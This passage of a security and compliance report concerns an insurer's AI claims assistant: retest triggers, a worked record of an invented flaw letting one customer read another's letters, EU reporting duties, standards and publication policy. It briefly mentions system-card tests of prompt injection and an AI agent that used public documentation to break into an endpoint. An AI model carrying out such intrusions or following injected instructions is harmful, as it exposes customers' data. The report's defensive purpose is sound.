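Software that the insurer has fully updated can still have flaws. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around MCP. Suppliers had released fixes for the five it had made public, but many of those it had reported privately still had no fix. A scanner that looks for publicly known flaws would not detect the flaws reported privately.

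The time between a flaw's discovery and its misuse is also getting shorter. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, reports that Anthropic will adopt the 30-day deadline in 2027 because AI makes other people more likely to find the same flaw. An annual test could leave a published flaw open for most of a year.

The insurer should instead retest the affected part of the system whenever one of these things happens:

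- Developers add an endpoint, a tool or a source of data.
- Somebody changes the model, the system prompt or a sharing setting.
- The insurer updates its inference server or tool server, or a supplier announces a flaw in either.
- The router changes its hosts or its terms.
- Logs show an attack, or a canary raises an alarm.

Software can rerun the tests in the table of callers and endpoints after every release, since the table lists the expected results. People still need to review the table, because the software won't test an endpoint that nobody has added.

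## Recording the findings in governance documents

The insurer's testers need to keep the exact request that exposed another customer's letter. Its directors need to know how many people the flaw affected, and a regulator may want proof that the fix works. The insurer can write one detailed record of each finding and copy the relevant parts into documents for each audience.

| Document | Main readers | What they use it for |
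|---|---|---|
| Interface inventory | Engineers and testers | Finding every endpoint, its owner and its intended callers |
| Risk register | Managers and directors | Deciding which weaknesses to fix first and which to tolerate |
| Technical file | Regulators and outside assessors | Checking how the system works and whether it meets its requirements |
| Supplier record | Purchasing, legal and security staff | Knowing which companies receive data, and on what terms |
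| Incident report | Authorities and affected people | Limiting the harm after something has gone wrong |
| System card or safety framework | Customers, researchers and the public | Judging a model or its developer |

A developer publishes a system card with a new model to describe the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. A safety framework sets out what the developer will do as its models become more capable. The insurer only runs a model, so it would be more likely to publish a page explaining how its assistant handles customers' data.

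### The record of the wrong-customer finding

In the insurer's test, customer B downloaded a letter from customer A's claim because the letters endpoint checked only that the caller had logged in. The dates, versions and log results below are invented too.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Interface | Letter downloads in the claims assistant, live for 14 months |
| Owner | Head of claims software |
| System version | Application server 4.7.2 |
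| Caller tested | Customer B, a test account with a valid login |
| Expected and observed result | Refuse / allowed |
| Data reached in the test | One invented letter from claim 70001 |
| Data within reach | Medical and financial letters of 120,000 claimants |
| Known misuse | One account opened 14 letters from 11 other people's claims on 2 September; logs cover only the last 90 days |
| Evidence | Recorded requests and replies of 9 November 2026, repeated by a second tester on 10 November |
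| Severity | High, ranked second of three findings; CVSS 6.5 |
| Fix | Ownership check added to the database query in version 4.7.3, 11 November |
| Retest | 12 November: B refused, A allowed, photo and invoice endpoints passed; repeat after any change to these endpoints |
| Remaining risk | Nobody can check about 11 months of earlier downloads or recall letters already copied |
| Accepted by | Chief operating officer, 16 November 2026, until 16 May 2027 |

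The version number lets a later reader tell whether the result still applies. If the insurer restores version 4.7.2 from a backup after a failed update, the flaw will come back, and staff can discover this by searching the records for that version.

The governance document lists separately how much data the testers opened, how much they could have opened, and how much anyone else actually opened. Public accounts of the breaches at McHire and Lilli often failed to distinguish between these numbers.

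Accepting a risk means deciding to live with whatever the fix didn't remove. The person who accepts it should have the authority to pay for further work, such as keeping logs for longer, and shouldn't be the developer who wrote the endpoint. The acceptance needs an end date because the person may leave or the reasons may change.

The record should not include session tokens or real customers' names. The testers used invented claims, so they can share their evidence widely, but the log search found real names, which the insurer should store separately. Together AI's leak began with samples of customers' prompts that the company had saved for testing.

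### What passes into each document

| Document | What it takes from the record | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Interface inventory | The endpoint, its owner, its intended callers and the date of the last test | Severity and the log results |
| Risk register | People affected, severity, fix, remaining risk, and who accepted it until when | The requests themselves |
| Technical file | Both version numbers, the signed test and retest reports, and the new check | Names of affected customers |
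| Supplier record | Nothing, because the insurer wrote the endpoint | Everything |
| Incident report | Known misuse, the kinds of data, likely harm and the fix | Steps for repeating the attack |
| Public page | A short account of the flaw and what the insurer did | Internal addresses and staff names |

The supplier record would need an entry for the router that kept claim records, including the deletion clause in its contract and the evidence that it broke that clause. Most insurers in the EU must already keep a register of contracts with technology suppliers under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's technology-risk law for financial firms.

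Each of the six documents can give the record's number and copy only the fields its readers need, because versions copied by hand would soon differ. If a later search finds another affected customer, staff correct the record and can see which documents to change.

The risk register also needs strict access controls while the flaws it lists remain open. An intruder who reads it learns where the insurer is weak and roughly how long the fixes will take.

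### Does the insurer need a technical file?

If the insurer also sells policies in Ireland, EU law becomes relevant. The EU AI Act imposes no duties on most AI systems (85%, by the European Commission's estimate when it proposed the law). Its detailed documentation rules apply to high-risk systems, which include those that assess risk or set prices for individuals' life and health insurance.

The *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), which the Commission issued in May, however, place claims management outside this category, even for health insurance, because such a system checks whether a claim is valid or how much to pay. If the final version keeps this reading, the insurer's windscreen assistant won't need a technical file under the Act. It does have to tell users that they are talking to an AI. If the insurer later had the assistant set prices for life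 insurance, it would become high-risk, even with a fraud-detection feature added.

For a high-risk system, the European Commission's text of *Article 11* requires a technical file before the system goes into service, which the provider must keep up to date. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name, which here would be the insurer.

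The European Commission's text of *Annex IV* lists the contents. Several items relate to interfaces:

- how the system interacts with other software, including other AI systems
- whether the provider offers it as an API, a download or in some other form
- which outside tools the provider used, and how the components fit together
- test logs, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
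- changes during the system's life

The only security information the annex requires is the "cybersecurity measures put in place". It doesn't require a list of endpoints or of who may call each one. A provider could mention encryption and passwords without revealing that nobody had tested whether one customer's account could access another's data. An assessor would learn much more from the insurer's table of callers and expected results.

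### What Article 15 means by security

The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity throughout a high-risk system's life. The system must resist outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change its use, outputs or performance. The insurer's open management endpoint would fail this requirement because a stranger could replace the model's weights.

The letters flaw is a less obvious fit because Customer B read a letter but changed nothing in the system. Article 15 lists confidentiality attacks among vulnerabilities specific to AI, but a missing condition in a database query can occur in any software. The general duty to reach an appropriate level of security probably covers the flaw.

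The word "appropriate" also leaves a provider unsure how much testing is enough. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, but that requirement doesn't mention cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in both Article 15 and the corresponding rules for large models.

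Technical standards should eventually fill some of the gaps. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

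The delay is one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules. Under the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as pricing life insurance, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. High-risk systems already in use on the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An insurer that started pricing life insurance with AI in November 2027 could run the system for years without a technical file.

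The regulation also repeats that a high-risk system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it meets those of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for hardware and software products. This applies only as far as the manufacturer's formal declaration covers the Article 15 requirements. The Cyber Resilience Act's full product rules start on 11 December 2027, nine days after the first high-risk rules.

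### Duties of the largest model developers

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models powerful and widespread enough to cause large-scale harm. *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the start date as 2 August 2025, which the postponement didn't change. These developers must test their models against attack, document the tests, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure. Using such a model does not by itself give the insurer any of these duties.

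The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary guide to meeting duties under the EU AI Act. In its safety and security chapter, developers commit to setting a security goal that specifies which kinds of attacker they intend to withstand. They also commit to requiring multi-factor login for anyone who can access the model's weights, reviewing the security of software that can access the weights, and limiting output that could help a thief extract them. They should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

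These are interface controls, but their main purpose is to protect the weights. In 2026, attackers copied customers' prompts at three model hosts, but nobody reported stolen weights. Article 55 doesn't clearly state whether protecting "the model" includes protecting its users' prompts.

Developers may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance with Article 55. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the code doesn't carry the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. The Commission hadn't requested such a standard for general-purpose models by October 2026.

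### Reporting a breach or an exploited flaw

An exposed interface can trigger reporting duties even if its owner doesn't need a technical file. These are the main ones in the EU:

| Law | What triggers a report | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A breach of personal data, unless it's unlikely to put people at risk | The company responsible for the data, to the data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware |
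| GDPR | A breach likely to put people at high risk | The same company, to those people | Without undue delay |
| DORA | A major technology incident at a financial firm | The firm, to its financial supervisor | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Cyber Resilience Act | An actively exploited vulnerability, or a severe security incident affecting a product | The manufacturer, to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72, final report later |
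| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | The provider, to the market surveillance authority | Usually 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 for the most widespread cases |

Under the GDPR, the insurer has 72 hours to notify the authority once it is reasonably certain that somebody has compromised personal data. A tester opening an invented letter isn't a breach. If staff found the 14 real downloads at 3 p.m. on Thursday 12 November, the deadline would be 3 p.m. on Sunday. The insurer can send what it knows by then and add details later. Because the letters include medical information, it should probably tell the 11 claimants as well.

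Deciding what to tell the other claimants is harder. The insurer has no evidence that anyone opened their letters, but its logs don't cover most of the time the flaw existed. The insurer should record how it assessed that gap. The GDPR requires companies to document every breach, including those they don't have to report, and an authority can ask for the reasoning.

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect in July 2026, is easily confused with a separate Digital Omnibus on data protection and cyber reporting, which is still under negotiation. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on the second on 21 October, and White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported that talks with Parliament would follow. The Council wants longer deadlines and a review of which breaches companies must report. Diario Sabemos'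 *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) pointed out on 3 November that no existing duty had changed, so the insurer should still plan for the GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting breaches.

*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, from Ireland's NCSC, confirms that manufacturers have had to report under the Act since 11 September 2026. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident. Companies use a single online platform for both. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) says that organisations supporting open-source software must also report, to the extent that they take part in developing the product. This could matter for the inference servers that many AI interfaces use.

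Under the definition that ComplexDiscovery quotes, a vulnerability counts as exploited only if there is reliable evidence of malicious use, so a researcher's demonstration wouldn't be enough. But the manufacturer doesn't have to find that evidence itself. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that a customer complaint or news article can start the reporting period, and that the duty continues after the manufacturer has stopped supporting the product. Support staff therefore need to know where to send a message such as "somebody got into my server through your software".

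The insurer's website isn't normally a product under this law, so the flaw involving the letters wouldn't need such a report. It could need one if the insurer offered a phone app that depended on the same endpoint, because the law can treat a remote service as part of a product.

The duty to report serious incidents under Article 73 of the AI Act starts on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, but the rules that define high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, the duty will probably apply to almost nobody. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* notes that a serious incident can include a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, so a large leak of medical records might eventually qualify. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) consultation offered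 a draft reporting template.

The European Commission's text of *Article 73* also prohibits a provider from changing the system before telling the authorities if the change could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This could conflict with an urgent fix. The insurer can reduce the problem by first saving a copy of the old version and its logs, which takes minutes and also helps its own staff.

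### Voluntary standards

No general law requires the insurer to follow the documents below, though a customer's contract or a public tender might.

| Document | Edition | What it asks for | What the insurer could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework, Measure 2.7 | Version 1.0, January 2023 | Evaluation and documentation of the system's security and resilience | The wrong-customer record and its retest |
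| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | NIST's general cybersecurity framework applied to AI | The inventory, access rules and incident plan |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2023 | A management system for AI, with named responsibilities and regular risk assessment | The risk register, supplier record and signed acceptance |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Version 2.1.1, December 2025 | Baseline security for AI models and systems, from design to disposal | Tests of each interface, and controls on its API |

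Measure 2.7 is only one sentence long, so an operator has to decide what a good evaluation includes. NIST's companion playbook suggests measurements, such as how long testers take to get past a control. The Cyber AI Profile is more detailed, but a company that cites it should specify which draft it used, because later versions may number or word the items differently.

Accredited auditors commonly issue certificates for only one of the four, ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate covers how the company manages AI, so an auditor could find that the insurer assigns owners, reviews risks and keeps records properly without ever logging in as customer B. Buyers sometimes wrongly treat such a certificate as proof that a product is secure.

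ETSI EN 304 223 is the document closest to the testers' work. It calls for developers who offer an API to outsiders to protect the system against attacks through it, for example by limiting the number of requests. It also calls for them to treat a major update as a new version and repeat their security tests. It is a European Standard ("EN") but not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so following it is good evidence of careful work but carries no legal presumption of conformity.

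### What system cards cover

Documents published by model developers concentrate on model behaviour. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) includes tests of prompt injection during coding, computer use and web browsing. Customers who want to connect an assistant to their email can use these results to compare models.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released the same month, has more about interfaces. According to the card, the agent runs commands in a sandbox, and its network access stays off unless the user allows it. These controls work even if the model follows a malicious instruction, although a user can weaken them by changing a setting.

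Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework also from February 2026, treats security mainly as protecting model weights from theft. It commits the company to regularly publishing risk reports.

Even with good results in all these areas, the insurer would still have important questions about the interface. Resistance to prompt injection wouldn't have prevented Asana's bug, and knowing that a coding agent is sandboxed doesn't tell the insurer who can read the prompts it sends. Providers publish some of the missing information elsewhere, describing cache separation in their API documentation and retention in their contracts, but a buyer has to know to look there.

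A system card could include a page on interfaces without becoming much longer. The page could list the ways to reach the model, how each one authenticates callers, which kinds of attacker the developer tested against and when, and which tests it left to companies deploying the model. The last item would be especially useful to the insurer, because a developer can't test the insurer's own database queries.

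### How much to publish

The main objection to publishing such details is that attackers read them too, as CodeWall's agent did with McKinsey's public documentation. Removing the documentation was a sensible emergency step, but the endpoint the agent used to get in would have been just as open without it. Strangers also soon find unlisted endpoints, as they did with the decoy servers.

vLLM's developers publish a list of the endpoints that their API key doesn't protect. An attacker can use that list, but an operator who hasn't read it may believe that setting a key has closed the whole server. Publication is clearly right here, because thousands of operators have to act on the information and no private message could reach them all.

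The case for publishing depends on who has to install the fix. Once the insurer has corrected its only copy of the letters endpoint, describing the flaw gives an attacker little to use against it. A software supplier's customers may take months to update, so the supplier has to publish the affected versions and the remedy early, but it can hold back a working demonstration. Ollama fixed Bleeding Llama well before the disclosure, but operators who didn't know the update was urgent had little reason to hurry.

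Until a weakness is fixed, the insurer can give the details to its regulator, its auditor and any supplier who can help, and publish only what customers need to protect themselves. Article 55 similarly requires authorities to keep the documents they receive confidential. But a company can also use secrecy to hide a flaw it doesn't want to pay to fix, so each decision to withhold something should have an owner and an end date, like an accepted risk.

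### Keeping the documents current

Critics of this kind of paperwork argue that it certifies a system that no longer exists, and there is good evidence for this. Google's map keys became sensitive without being changed, and some of the relays that Wu and colleagues tested gave different results about two weeks later. A signed report can also give readers more confidence than the test justified, as McHire's earlier penetration tests probably did.

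The law only partly addresses this criticism. Article 11 requires an up-to-date technical file, and under the European Commission's guidance, a substantial modification may require a new formal assessment of a high-risk system. But many security changes are small, and enabling a service, opening a port or changing a sharing option could expose every record without counting as a substantial modification.

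Event-triggered updates work better for these. The insurer already plans to retest after certain changes, and staff can use the same events to identify which documents to review.

| Event | Documents to review |
|---|---|
| New endpoint, tool or data source | Inventory, risk register and technical file |
| New model or system prompt | Technical file and any public statement about the assistant's behaviour |
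| Router changes its hosts or terms | Supplier record and risk register |
| Somebody finds unauthorised access | The finding's record, incident report and risk register |
| Supplier announces a flaw | Inventory, to see where the insurer uses the software, then the risk register |

Triggers work only if somebody notices the event. A developer who sets up an unofficial tool server won't file a change notice, and staff who receive dozens of notices a week may approve them without reading them. Scheduled reviews can still catch what the triggers miss.

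A simple estimate shows how the two methods work together. Let p be the share of changes that trigger an update, d the average number of days it then takes, and T the number of days between scheduled reviews. If missed changes happen evenly over time, each waits an average of half the interval:

`average days out of date = p × d + (1 − p) × T / 2`

With annual reviews and no triggers, a change goes unrecorded for about 183 days on average. If triggers catch 80% of changes and staff update the documents in two days, the average falls to about 38 days. With quarterly reviews, the average is about 46 days without triggers and about 11 with them. The 80% figure is a guess, but the insurer can measure its own rate by counting the unreported changes each scheduled review finds.

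Software can do some of this work. The insurer can generate its inventory from the proxy's settings every night and compare it with the previous day's, which would reveal a new endpoint by morning. It can attach each automated test result to the software version that produced it. People still have to decide whether a new endpoint should exist and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The insurer should keep old versions of its documents instead of overwriting them. If a claimant complains in 2028 about a letter that somebody read in 2026, staff will need to know which version of the interface was running then, what the testers had checked and what the chief operating officer knew when accepting the risk.
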